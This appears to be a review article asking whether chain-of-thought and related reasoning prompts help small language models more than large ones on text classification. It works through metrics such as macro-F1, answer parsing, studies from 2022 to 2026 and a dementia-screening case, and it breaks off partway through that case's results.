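# Does reasoning-augmented prompting help small language models more than large ones? Evidence from text classification

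## The question and the prompting methods

Text classification assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, ironic or not ironic, or one of four news topics. The older method is to train a separate program for each task on labelled examples, often thousands of them. A language model, a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), can classify text without this separate training. The user puts an instruction, the candidate labels and the text into a prompt, and the model continues it with a label.

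Reasoning-augmented prompting methods change this procedure in different ways. The model may write out reasons before it gives the label, the prompt may contain worked examples with reasons from a stronger model, the user may run the model several times and take a vote on the label, or a program may have the model explore several lines of thought. Researchers developed these methods largely on arithmetic and puzzles, where each step depends on the one before. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) argue that classification depends more on meaning and context than on deduction, so the benefit may not carry over. The question is whether these methods still improve classification, and whether small models gain more than large ones.

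Size here means the number of parameters, the learned numbers inside a model. Researchers have not agreed on an upper limit for "small" models. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) cites published limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, as well as definitions based only on whether a model runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware. Below, "small" means up to about 10 billion parameters unless otherwise stated.

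### Why small models matter

Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, estimate the memory a model needs by multiplying its number of parameters by the bits that store each one. At 32 bits, a model of 8 billion parameters fills 32 gigabytes. At 4 bits it fills 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Many small models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, though often not the training data or code. A downloaded copy doesn't change, so another researcher can repeat the labelling later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it serves over the internet.

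Privacy is often the deciding reason to use a small model. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026), a study of which government documents an agency may withhold, uses a 9-billion-parameter model because sending uncleared documents to an outside company is often legally or politically untenable. Patient notes raise the same difficulty, and *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) adds that places such as dental schools may be unable to obtain the hardware to run a large model locally.

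Small models also account for most downloads. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those under 10 billion parameters made up about 75% of downloads, including 33.8% for the 7-to-9-billion range. Downloads are an imperfect sign of use because automated test systems fetch small models repeatedly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports a lopsided distribution, in which the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

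*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) gives an estimate of the gap a better prompt would have to close. It compares five local models with four commercial ones on 34 political-science tasks. With the best model of each kind chosen for each task, the commercial models led by an average of 0.015 on the F1 score, a measure explained below. The lead was about 0.05 on the most complex tasks, which had many labels or several outputs per text. The local models ran on one laptop with their reasoning modes off, but they had 14 to 31 billion parameters, so the gap could well be wider for small models. Cost was a minor factor at this scale, since the 16,425 predictions would have cost about $71 with the more expensive OpenAI model, or less than half a cent each. Millions of texts would cost much more, but a reasoning prompt reduces the saving from using a local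 model because the model has to write many more tokens per text.

### Getting a label out of generated text

A prompt may include demonstrations, which are example texts with their correct labels. A prompt without demonstrations is called zero-shot, and one with them is called few-shot. Demonstrations do not change the model's parameters. They come before the new text and show, among other things, what an answer should look like.

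The model returns a string of tokens, and a second program, the parser, turns that string into a label. The score therefore depends on the parser as well as the model. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) defines the parser as a function from strings to the label set plus one extra symbol, ⊥, for "no label found". Its experiment used 200 news articles in four topics, with up to eight demonstrations. With five demonstrations, a weak parser failed on 76% of outputs from Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and gave a macro-F1 of 0.256. A better parser gave 0.785 in the same condition. The paper attributes the failures to punctuation around the label, but its printed code looks for the label anywhere in the output, so the cause is unclear.

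A small model's results in the same experiment show why this matters when comparing model sizes. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.525 with no demonstrations and 0.865 with one. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the model could already tell the topics apart and lacked only the answer format. This is plausible because the experiment cut every output off at 20 tokens, so a model that began with a preamble might never reach its label. One example can hardly teach four topics, but it can show that the answer should be a single word. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), on bar-exam questions, likewise reports far fewer unreadable answers from two Llama models once the prompt included an example.

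Formatting errors are more common among small models, but large models make them too. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) covers 36 open-weight models of 135 million to 70 billion parameters and finds that larger ones tend to make fewer such errors. Yet Llama 3 70B broke the requested format on more than 60% of open-ended mathematics answers. On clinical notes, *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) reports extraction-related error rates of 2.4% for 14-billion-parameter models, 21.0% for 8-billion ones and 19.0% for those of 3 to 4 billion. Most of these errors were endless repetitions.

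The way researchers score unreadable answers can determine whether a reasoning prompt appears to improve accuracy. Suppose that direct prompting on 100 messages yields 60 right answers, 20 wrong and 20 unreadable, and that a reasoning prompt yields 74 right, 24 wrong and 2 unreadable. Accuracy rises from 60% to 74% if unreadable answers count as wrong, the rule in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, but only from 75% to 75.5% if they are left out. Hilbig left them out, which did no harm because only 95 of 147,825 outputs were unreadable. The two rules can support opposite conclusions about a small model that often fails to answer in the right form.

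Reasoning can make a parser extract the wrong label, because the text before the answer may mention several labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a parser that searches backwards from the end of the output, so that a first guess in the reasoning does not override the final answer.

### One message, five methods

The message in this example and the model outputs that follow are invented. The message is "Third cancelled train this week. I do so love a quiet morning on platform 4." The possible labels are *ironic* and *not ironic*, and the correct one is *ironic*.

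**Direct prompting.** The model receives an instruction to choose one of the two labels, the message, and a required format: the word "Answer:" and then the label. It returns "Answer: not ironic", perhaps because "love" and "quiet" usually appear in pleasant messages. Write $x$ for the message, $Y$ for the label set, $y$ for a label and $p$ for the probabilities that the model assigns after reading the prompt. The prediction is the likeliest label:

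$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} p(y \mid x)$$

In practice the program rarely computes this maximum. It lets the model generate text, sometimes with deliberate randomness, and parses the result.

**Chain-of-thought.** The prompt is the same except for an added line such as "Let's think step by step", the wording that Guo and colleagues used. Now the model returns: "The writer has lost three trains in a week. Hardly anyone enjoys that, so 'love' probably means the opposite. Answer: ironic." With $z$ for the written reasoning, the model first produces $z$ and then a label that depends on both the message and the reasoning:

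$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, z)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from". The formula doesn't require $z$ to be sound. If the model had opened with "The writer enjoys quiet mornings", the label would probably have been based on that sentence instead. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version of the method. Its prompt contained demonstrations made up of a question, a chain of thought and an answer, and the baseline prompt used the same kind of demonstrations without the chain of thought.

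A **few-shot prompt with teacher-generated rationales** gives the small model labeled demonstrations, each with a rationale, or reason for the label, that a larger model (the teacher) wrote in advance. For example, the small model receives the text "Great, my phone died just before the interview", the reason "A dead phone is bad luck, and the writer praises it, so the praise is mock praise", and the label *ironic*. A sincere example follows in the same form, and then the train message. The model returns "A cancelled train is bad luck, and the writer claims to love it. Answer: ironic." The teacher never sees the train message, so it only provides a pattern to copy, which may not fit the next case. Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, built prompts this way, with GPT-4o and the 405-billion-parameter Llama as teachers. The fair baseline is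 a prompt with the same demonstrations but no rationales, because any improvement over a zero-shot prompt could come from the examples alone.

**A five-way vote.** This method, self-consistency, comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The program sends the chain-of-thought prompt five times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and the five outputs end in *ironic*, *not ironic*, *ironic*, *ironic* and *not ironic*. It discards the reasoning and keeps the commonest label, here *ironic* by three to two. For $K$ samples with labels $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(K)}$:

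$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[y^{(k)} = y\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when sample $k$ gave label $y$ and 0 otherwise. Voting requires that different samples can give the same answer, which a fixed label set guarantees. Whether the vote corrects errors depends on how often a single sample is right.

**A three-branch tree.** In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) use a program to manage the reasoning. The program first has the model generate three opening thoughts about the message: "The writer likes quiet", "Three cancellations are a nuisance, yet the writer claims to love the result" and "The message simply reports a delay". It then has the model rate how promising each thought is, keeps the second, and sends it back to the model to continue. The model returns "Answer: ironic." If each rating takes one call, the program calls the model five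 times: once for the thoughts, three times for the ratings and once for the ending. Taherinezhad and colleagues imitated this method with a single prompt that tells the model to write out the views of three experts, with no program to score or discard anything.

### F1 and macro-F1

Suppose a model labels 100 messages, of which 20 are ironic.

| | Model answers "ironic" | Model answers "not ironic" | Total |
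|---|---|---|---|
| Truly ironic | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Truly not ironic | 18 | 62 | 80 |

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is 74%. Precision for the ironic class is the share of "ironic" answers that are correct, 12 of 30 or 0.40. Recall is the share of ironic messages that the model found, 12 of 20 or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.40 \times 0.60}{0.40 + 0.60} = 0.48$$

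The same calculation for the other class gives 0.83. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 0.65, so the 20 ironic messages count as much as the 80 others.

A model that answers "not ironic" every time is useless, yet its accuracy is 80%, better than the 74% above. Its macro-F1 is only 0.44. Macro-F1 therefore exposes label bias, the tendency to give one label too often, which F1 for a single class can hide. If half the messages were ironic, a model that always answered "ironic" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67 for that class, without distinguishing ironic messages from the rest. Taherinezhad and colleagues report F1 for one class and Guo and colleagues report macro-F1, so their scores are not directly comparable.

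*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) found two formulas in use under the name macro-F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 and rank models differently. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that the second version is harder to interpret because it does not split into one contribution per class. For the table above, the first formula gives 0.65 and the second gives 0.66. The difference is small, but some of the gains that Guo and colleagues report for reasoning are only a point or two out of 100.

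### Gains and differences in gains

The gain of a model is its score with a reasoning method minus its score with direct prompting, on the same data. The difference in gains is the small model's gain minus the large model's:

$$D = G_{\text{small}} - G_{\text{large}}, \qquad G = S_{\text{reasoning}} - S_{\text{direct}}$$

$D$ is also how much the gap between the two models shrinks when both switch to the reasoning method. It can be positive even if the gap stays wide, or if reasoning harms both models but harms the large one more.

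"Helps small models more" has other readings besides this one. The following invented results are averages over ten tasks.

| | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Points gained | Share of errors removed | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 68% | 8 | 20% (8 of 40) | 6 of 10 |
| Large model | 90% | 94% | 4 | 40% (4 of 10) | 9 of 10 |

The small model gained twice as many points as the large one, and $D$ is 4. But the large model removed twice as large a share of its errors. It also improved on more of the tasks, so its gain was more dependable, while the small model did not improve on four tasks out of ten. Someone who wants to replace the large model with the small one may not care about any of these measures, because the small model reaches 68% with reasoning and the large one reaches 90% without it.

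The small model gained more points partly because it started at 60% and had 40 points of room to improve, while the large model started at 90% and had only 10. A similar effect appears in Guo and colleagues' results on tweets that their own writers had marked as sarcastic or not. Switching from direct prompting to chain-of-thought raised the macro-F1 (out of 100) of the small model Qwen3-8B from 31.97 to 52.99, a gain of 21 points, and that of the much larger GPT-5.2 from 74.95 to 75.25. In the same experiment, however, DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model with a modest starting score of 53.68, gained almost 7 points, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that started at 62.14, lost almost 10. In these four cases the gain follows the starting score more closely than it follows size. A low starting score leaves room for a gain but doesn't guarantee one, and a high score leaves more room to fall. To separate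 the effect of size from that of starting score, a study needs small and large models that begin at similar levels, or enough models to adjust for the starting level statistically.

A difference in gains is also harder to measure than a single gain. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting an improvement of 0.04 to 0.05 in F1 with 80% probability would take at least about 700 texts. $D$ combines the random errors of two gains. If those errors are independent and about equally large, the variance doubles, and detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 1,400 texts per model.

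A study that tests reasoning methods only on small models measures $G_{\text{small}}$ but not $G_{\text{large}}$, so it cannot compare the two gains. Large models might have gained as much or more from the same prompts. Taherinezhad and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning "primarily benefited smaller models". Their study covered nine text-only models of up to 405 billion parameters, but they tried the reasoning methods on only three of them, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each.

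## Early experiments: effects of model size and of task type, 2022 to 2024

The first large experiments on chain-of-thought prompting suggested that small models gain less from it than large ones, or even do worse with it. Wei and colleagues ran the same prompts on models of about 350 million to 540 billion parameters and concluded that only the largest benefited. Later work has overturned their rule about size but largely confirmed another of their findings, that the gain depends on the kind of task.

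### Model size in 2022

Three model families came in several sizes: OpenAI's GPT-3 (presumably 350 million to 175 billion parameters), Google's LaMDA (422 million to 137 billion) and Google's PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion). Two other models, UL2 and Codex, came in one size each. The tasks were five sets of math word problems, five sets of commonsense questions and two toy puzzles with symbols. For most of the math sets, the researchers wrote eight solved examples by hand and included them in every prompt.

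Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters. It lowered the scores of most models under 10 billion. Wei and colleagues read the outputs and found that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, then gave worse answers than they did without the steps.

Their appendix lists the results at every size. The table below gives PaLM's results on three of the tasks. GSM8K consists of school math problems with numerical answers. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that depend on several facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. In the sports task, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The last two tasks are close to text classification, since the model picks one of two labels. Each cell shows accuracy in percent, first with direct prompting and then with chain-of-thought prompting.

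| PaLM model | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Sports plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9 → 4.1 | 55.6 → 53.5 | 55.1 → 75.2 |
| 62 billion | 9.6 → 29.9 | 58.4 → 63.4 | 72.1 → 93.6 |
| 540 billion | 17.9 → 56.9 | 68.6 → 77.8 | 80.5 → 95.4 |

On GSM8K, reasoning-augmented prompting lowered the smallest model's score by 0.8 points and raised the largest model's by 39.0, a difference of 39.8 points in the large model's favor. On StrategyQA, the difference was 11.3 points, also in the large model's favor. But the 62-billion-parameter model already gained 20 points on GSM8K, so the 100-billion-parameter threshold was only approximate, even in the data it was based on.

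The sports task is an exception at the small end too. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 20.1 points and the 540-billion model gained 14.9. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because the large model started at 80.5% and had less room to improve. It removed 76% of its errors, against 45% for the small model. Still, the small model's gain doesn't fit a rule that small models gain nothing. The task may have suited a small model because the reasoning is so short. In the example from the prompt, the model has to recall that João Moutinho plays soccer and that the NFC championship belongs to American football, and then notice the mismatch. With LaMDA, however, the 8-billion version gained only 2.1 points on the same task, while the 137-billion version gained 26.3.

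Some of the failures at small sizes had little to do with reasoning. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often gave no answer that a parser could read, because they repeated themselves or wrote steps that never reached a conclusion. The scores support this. On StrategyQA, where guessing between yes and no should give about half, the smallest GPT-3 model fell from 20.6% with direct prompting to 0.9% with chain-of-thought. On the sports task, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 0.0% with direct prompting and 4.4% with chain-of-thought, which is hard to explain unless most answers came in the wrong form. Wei and colleagues add that small models also failed because they were weak at arithmetic and could not reliably copy a pattern of steps onto new symbols, even when the prompt spelled the pattern out.

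Two control prompts on LaMDA 137B help show what the written steps contributed. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave it extra tokens to compute with but no reasoning. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. On the sports task, direct prompting scored 59.5%, the dots 61.6%, reasoning after the answer 63.0% and ordinary chain-of-thought 85.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from writing the reasoning before choosing a label.

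Who wrote the reasoning in the examples also mattered. When two other team members wrote it for the same sports examples, accuracy was 75.4% and 81.1%, so the gain ranged from about 16 to 26 points depending on the writer. A single set of rationales, whether from a person or a teacher model, is therefore an unreliable basis for estimating the gain.

Wei and colleagues expected chain-of-thought prompting to help most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and direct prompting improves little with model size. Much of text classification does not meet the first condition. Neither do one-step arithmetic problems, on which the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fell from 90.9% to 88.8% with chain-of-thought. They also warned that a model is much more likely to reach the right answer through faulty steps when there are only two or a few possible answers.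 An improvement on a two-label task is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning.

### Explanations attached to demonstrations

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, added explanations to the demonstrations in a prompt, the closest precursor to teacher-generated rationales. They tested models of about 1 to 280 billion parameters on 40 difficult tasks. The explanation came after the answer in each demonstration, so the model read reasons but did not have to write any before choosing an answer. Only the largest model benefited. Explanations also worked better than similar control texts, which suggests that the link between an example and its explanation mattered. Explanations that the researchers had tuned by hand on a few extra questions helped considerably more than untuned ones.

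Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested both orders on four large models and included a real classification task, E-SNLI. Each E-SNLI item has two sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The prompt held 32 demonstrations with explanations written by human annotators, and the test set had 250 items. The scores below are accuracies in percent, averaged over three or five random choices of demonstrations.

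| Model | Labels only | Explanation, then label | Label, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175 billion) | 44.0 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

When asked to explain before giving the label, three of the four models scored lower, with InstructGPT dropping 15 points. The fourth, a later OpenAI model, gained 6.5 points, but the standard deviation of its score across sets of demonstrations was larger, at 7.6 points. Putting the explanation after the label was safer, changing scores by between −0.6 and +5.4 points. Explaining first raised all four models' scores by 3 to 5 points on one question-answering task. On a second, synthetic question-answering task, it lowered OPT's score by 11 points and raised text-davinci-002's by 15.

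Explaining before answering lowered OPT's score by 4.7 points and raised text-davinci-002's by 6.5. The two models probably had the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. Ye and Durrett could not find the cause because OpenAI had not described how text-davinci-002 differed from InstructGPT. In hindsight, the result looks like an early sign that training matters as much as scale.

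The study also checked whether the explanations supported the model's labels and matched the given text. On E-SNLI, when InstructGPT gave its label before its explanation, the explanation supported the label 98.8% of the time, but the label was right only 62.0% of the time. The model could evidently justify a wrong label about as readily as a right one. On the synthetic task, where a program could check every statement, its explanations contradicted or misreported the text in more than a quarter of cases, even when they came before the answer.

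Ye and Durrett improved InstructGPT's accuracy on E-SNLI more by fitting a small adjustment to its label probabilities than by adding explanations. The adjustment, which can correct label bias among other errors, raised accuracy from 56.8% to 61.9% with no explanations and no labels beyond the original 32. Adding explanations after the labels had raised it by only 2.6 points. The explanations still helped identify wrong answers, which tended to come with explanations that strayed from the text. With 128 labeled examples, the adjustment reached 63.9% without explanations and 68.5% when it also took into account how much the explanation overlapped with the first sentence. A study that compares a rationale prompt only with an uncorrected baseline may therefore credit reasoning with a gain that a simple correction would also have produced.

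Follow-up work looked at which parts of an explanation matter. In *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) altered explanations on three controlled tasks and found that both the sequence of intermediate results and the natural-language wording contributed. Demonstrations also worked better together when they showed different reasoning skills. A survey by Yu, He and colleagues (2023), *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies*, reports that entirely wrong rationales can help about as much as correct ones if each step follows from the text before it. If that holds for classification, a gain from teacher-generated rationales would not show that the small model had learned the teacher's reasons, because it might only have learned to work through the text before answering.

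Examples without reasoning can also affect small and large models differently, which further complicates the comparison between sizes. In Dwivedi and Soni's news-topic experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had probably lacked only the answer format. Two such examples raised its macro-F1 by 0.34 and lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.907 to 0.635, a difference of 0.61 in the small model's favor. With eight examples, the small model's score fell back to 0.553.

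### The effect of task type

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) screened all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct prompting on the same model and dataset. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper tried several prompts of one kind, the researchers used the best-performing one. They excluded self-consistency and Tree-of-Thought search, which call the model many times.

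The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking coin flips, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, including text classification, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues did not count this 0.7-point difference as a success, because chain-of-thought uses more computation and a fair comparison would allow the same amount without it, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

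Researchers may prefer to publish methods that worked, so the team also tested 14 models on 20 datasets, without demonstrations, and found the same pattern. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose from 22.6% to 50.2% on math and from 45.2% to 56.1% on symbolic tasks. It barely changed on commonsense questions (74.8% to 75.7%) or on "soft reasoning", the team's name for tasks such as reading comprehension and murder mysteries (58.3% to 60.3%). Accuracy on knowledge questions rose 4.2 points, but much of that gain came from questions that involved math. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from items in which the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

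The researchers also tested 182 pairs of model and dataset outside math and symbolic tasks, and 59 showed a statistically significant improvement. Nearly half of those 59 were on MMLU and its harder version, where math questions accounted for most of the improvement.

To find out why chain-of-thought helps most on formal problems, the team separated planning from execution. On math and logic problems, the models first wrote a plan, such as a short computer program, and then either answered at once, worked through the plan in words, or passed it to software to run. In many cases, the plan alone accounted for little of the gain. Working through it step by step helped more, and running it with software usually worked best. This suggests that chain-of-thought helps mainly by keeping track of intermediate results. Deciding whether a review is positive or a tweet is sarcastic involves few intermediate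 results, which would explain why the method helps little with such tasks.

The 20 datasets are only a proxy for text classification, because none was an ordinary sentiment or topic task. But in most of them the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, and the full results allow a direct comparison of small and large models from the same family. The table shows gains in percentage points and the difference in gains, $D$, calculated from the average scores for each task group.

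| Task group | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | $D$ | Qwen 2 7B | Qwen 2 72B | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Knowledge | +4.0 | +3.2 | +0.8 | +6.1 | +6.0 | +0.1 |
| Soft reasoning | +1.2 | +3.8 | −2.6 | −5.0 | +0.9 | −5.9 |
| Symbolic | +16.8 | +11.0 | +5.8 | +8.5 | +10.5 | −2.0 |
| Math | +31.8 | +30.0 | +1.8 | +37.6 | +34.6 | +3.0 |

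On commonsense and knowledge questions, the small and large models gained almost exactly the same amount. On soft reasoning, probably the closest group to difficult text classification, the large models benefited more from the method in both families. One dataset, BiGGen Bench, exaggerates the gap for Qwen because the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by almost 24 points on its free-form questions. Without that dataset, $D$ for Qwen is still about −4.

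The effect of chain-of-thought prompting varied a good deal between datasets, which the averages don't show. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 6.4 points and Llama 3.1 70B's by 0.9. On stories about where people have put things, it raised the 70B model's score by 21.8 points and the 8B model's by 2.0, but without it the 70B model had scored almost 10 points lower than the 8B model.

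On StrategyQA, reasoning prompts helped the larger model more in 2022 but the smaller models more in 2024. In 2022, PaLM 8B lost 2.1 points and PaLM 540B gained 9.2. In 2024, Llama 3.1 8B gained 5.1 points and the 70-billion model 1.5, while Qwen 2 7B gained 8.4 and the 72-billion model 4.8. These results show that a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters can benefit from reasoning prompts on a task where earlier models of that size did worse with them. They don't prove that small models now gain more than large ones, because the prompts were different and the large models of 2024 had less room to improve.

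### Why the size threshold no longer holds

The model size above which reasoning prompts help had fallen by late 2023, when Yu and colleagues put it at about 10 billion parameters. A year later, a clear threshold was hard to find. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Sprague and colleagues measured the gain from reasoning prompts in two models of about the same size. Llama 2 7B gained 0.2 points (from 4.0% to 4.2%), while Qwen 2 7B gained 40.4 (from 13.3% to 53.7%). Llama 3.1 8B gained 33.4 points, not far below the 41.6 points gained by Llama 3.1 70B.

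The most likely explanation is a change in training. The base models of 2022 had learned mainly to continue ordinary text, so researchers used prompts with eight worked examples to get them to reason step by step. Developers have since added worked solutions to the training data. Yu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such samples might explain why models trained to follow instructions responded better to chain-of-thought prompting. Sprague and colleagues write that current training methods reinforce step-by-step reasoning so strongly that Llama 3.1 uses it on suitable problems without being asked. A small model with this training no longer has to infer from a few examples how a solution should look.

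The comparison between Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2 7B can't isolate this cause, because the newer model also differs in the amount and quality of its other training data. It may also have seen some of the test problems, which the researchers did not rule out. The comparison does show that 7 billion parameters can be enough for chain-of-thought to work.

The change also makes experiments harder to design. If a model reasons by default, leaving "think step by step" out of the prompt doesn't ensure a direct answer, so the measured gain from reasoning will be too small. Sprague and colleagues guarded against this by telling the models to answer immediately and checking how early in the output the answer appeared.

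Training on worked solutions doesn't guarantee a gain in classification. In the sarcasm results of Guo and colleagues, described earlier, chain-of-thought improved Qwen3-8B's performance but worsened Llama 3.1 8B's. Skills that small models acquire in training can also be narrow. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026), small models trained on grid puzzles did much worse when only the size of the grid changed.

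The newer models also let researchers test whether more powerful reasoning helps with tasks that depend on judgment. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) collects 23 difficult tasks, most with 200 questions each. It compares GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers. It also compares two general-purpose Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives accuracy in percent on five of the tasks.

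| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a long list | 6.5 | 90.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.5 | 73.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Judging causes | 54.0 | 54.0 | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Choosing the funniest caption | 23.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Sarcasm, three messages at once | 38.5 | 24.0 | 27.0 | 37.5 |

The reasoning model, o3-mini, scored far higher than GPT-4o on counting and arithmetic, about the same on causation, and lower on humor and sarcasm. Across all 23 tasks, Kazemi and colleagues found that reasoning helped least with commonsense, humor, sarcasm and causation. Larger size helped least with mostly the same kinds of task. Sarcasm was an exception, perhaps because the model had to get three messages right to earn one point. This scoring rule also makes the sarcasm scores lower than accuracy on single messages. If errors on the three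 messages were independent, GPT-4o would have been right on about 73% of individual messages and o3-mini on about 62%.

These scores are from early 2025 and don't show what current models can do. The gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini also reflects all the differences between the two models. But a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its much larger R1 model shows the same contrast. It scored 36.0% on multistep arithmetic, more than six times GPT-4o's score, and 22.0% on sarcasm, well below GPT-4o's 38.5%.

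## Dementia screening from speech: a study reporting gains for small models

Sprague, Kazemi and their colleagues found that reasoning helped little with the kind of judgment that dementia screening requires. Taherinezhad and colleagues nevertheless report that reasoning prompts helped small models recognize dementia in transcripts of speech. Their abstract reports that rationales from a larger model raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.72 to 0.76, and that a prompt simulating a panel of experts raised it from 0.65 to 0.71. The full results are weaker, because rationales improved scores on the test speakers for only one of three small models.

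### The task and the models

The study's 237 speakers each described the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing that clinicians use to prompt spontaneous speech. Specialists had diagnosed 122 of them with cognitive impairment and judged the other 115 normal. Amazon's software transcribed the recordings, and the language model had to label each transcript "AD", for Alzheimer's disease, or "Healthy". Clues to impairment include repetition, filler words, simple sentences and a disorganized account of the picture, but none is decisive alone, since healthy people also use filler words.

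The researchers drew demonstrations from 116 speakers and compared settings on a validation set of 50 others. They kept the remaining 71 speakers, 35 impaired and 36 normal, for the final test. They scored the prompts by F1 for the impaired class alone, so a program that always answers "AD" would score 0.70 on the validation set and 0.66 on the test set. Several of the scores below are no higher than these.

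The study tested nine text-only models. With demonstrations but no rationales, the large and commercial models scored highest on the test set, with 0.79 for Llama 70B and DeepSeek-R1, 0.80 for Llama 405B, and 0.81 for GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among the small models, Llama 3B and Mistral's Ministral 8B scored 0.73, Llama 8B scored 0.72, and MedAlpaca 7B, which was trained on medical text, scored 0.67. The researchers then tried reasoning prompts on Llama 3B, Llama 8B and Ministral 8B.

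### How the reasoning prompts worked

In the first method, each demonstration included a short rationale written by the small model, GPT-4o or Llama 405B. A prompt contained between 2 and 12 demonstrations, half from impaired speakers and half from healthy ones. A separate program represented every transcript as a list of numbers and picked those closest to their group's average, so that the examples were typical of each group. The small model then wrote a brief rationale about the new speaker, followed by a label.

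Both the small and the larger models wrote their rationales from a prompt that gave them the transcript and its correct label and told them to explain the categorization. They wrote rationales only for training speakers, so the procedure did not reveal the test speakers' labels.

The second method was self-consistency. The researchers ran the prompt containing Llama 405B's rationales five times per speaker, and did this at temperatures of 0 and 0.5. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At 0 it should always choose the most likely token, and at 0.5 it sometimes chooses others.

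The third method was the one-prompt panel of three experts, here without demonstrations. Each expert had up to two steps of reasoning before the model gave a consensus label. One version did not specify the experts' professions, while the other named a language and cognition specialist, a neurocognitive researcher and a speech-language pathologist.

### Results with rationales

The table compares F1 on the validation and test sets. The validation columns use Llama 405B's rationales, which gave the largest gains on that set. The last column gives the best of the three rationale sources for each model on the test set.

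| Model | Validation, no rationales | Validation, with rationales | Test, no rationales | Test, best rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 (its own) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 (GPT-4o) |
| Llama 8B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.78 (Llama 405B) |

Rationales raised the three models' scores by 0.14, 0.16 and 0.04 on the validation set, but changed them by −0.07, −0.01 and +0.06 on the test set. Only the model with the smallest validation gain improved on new speakers. Llama 3B's best test score with rationales, 0.66, is the score for labeling every speaker impaired.

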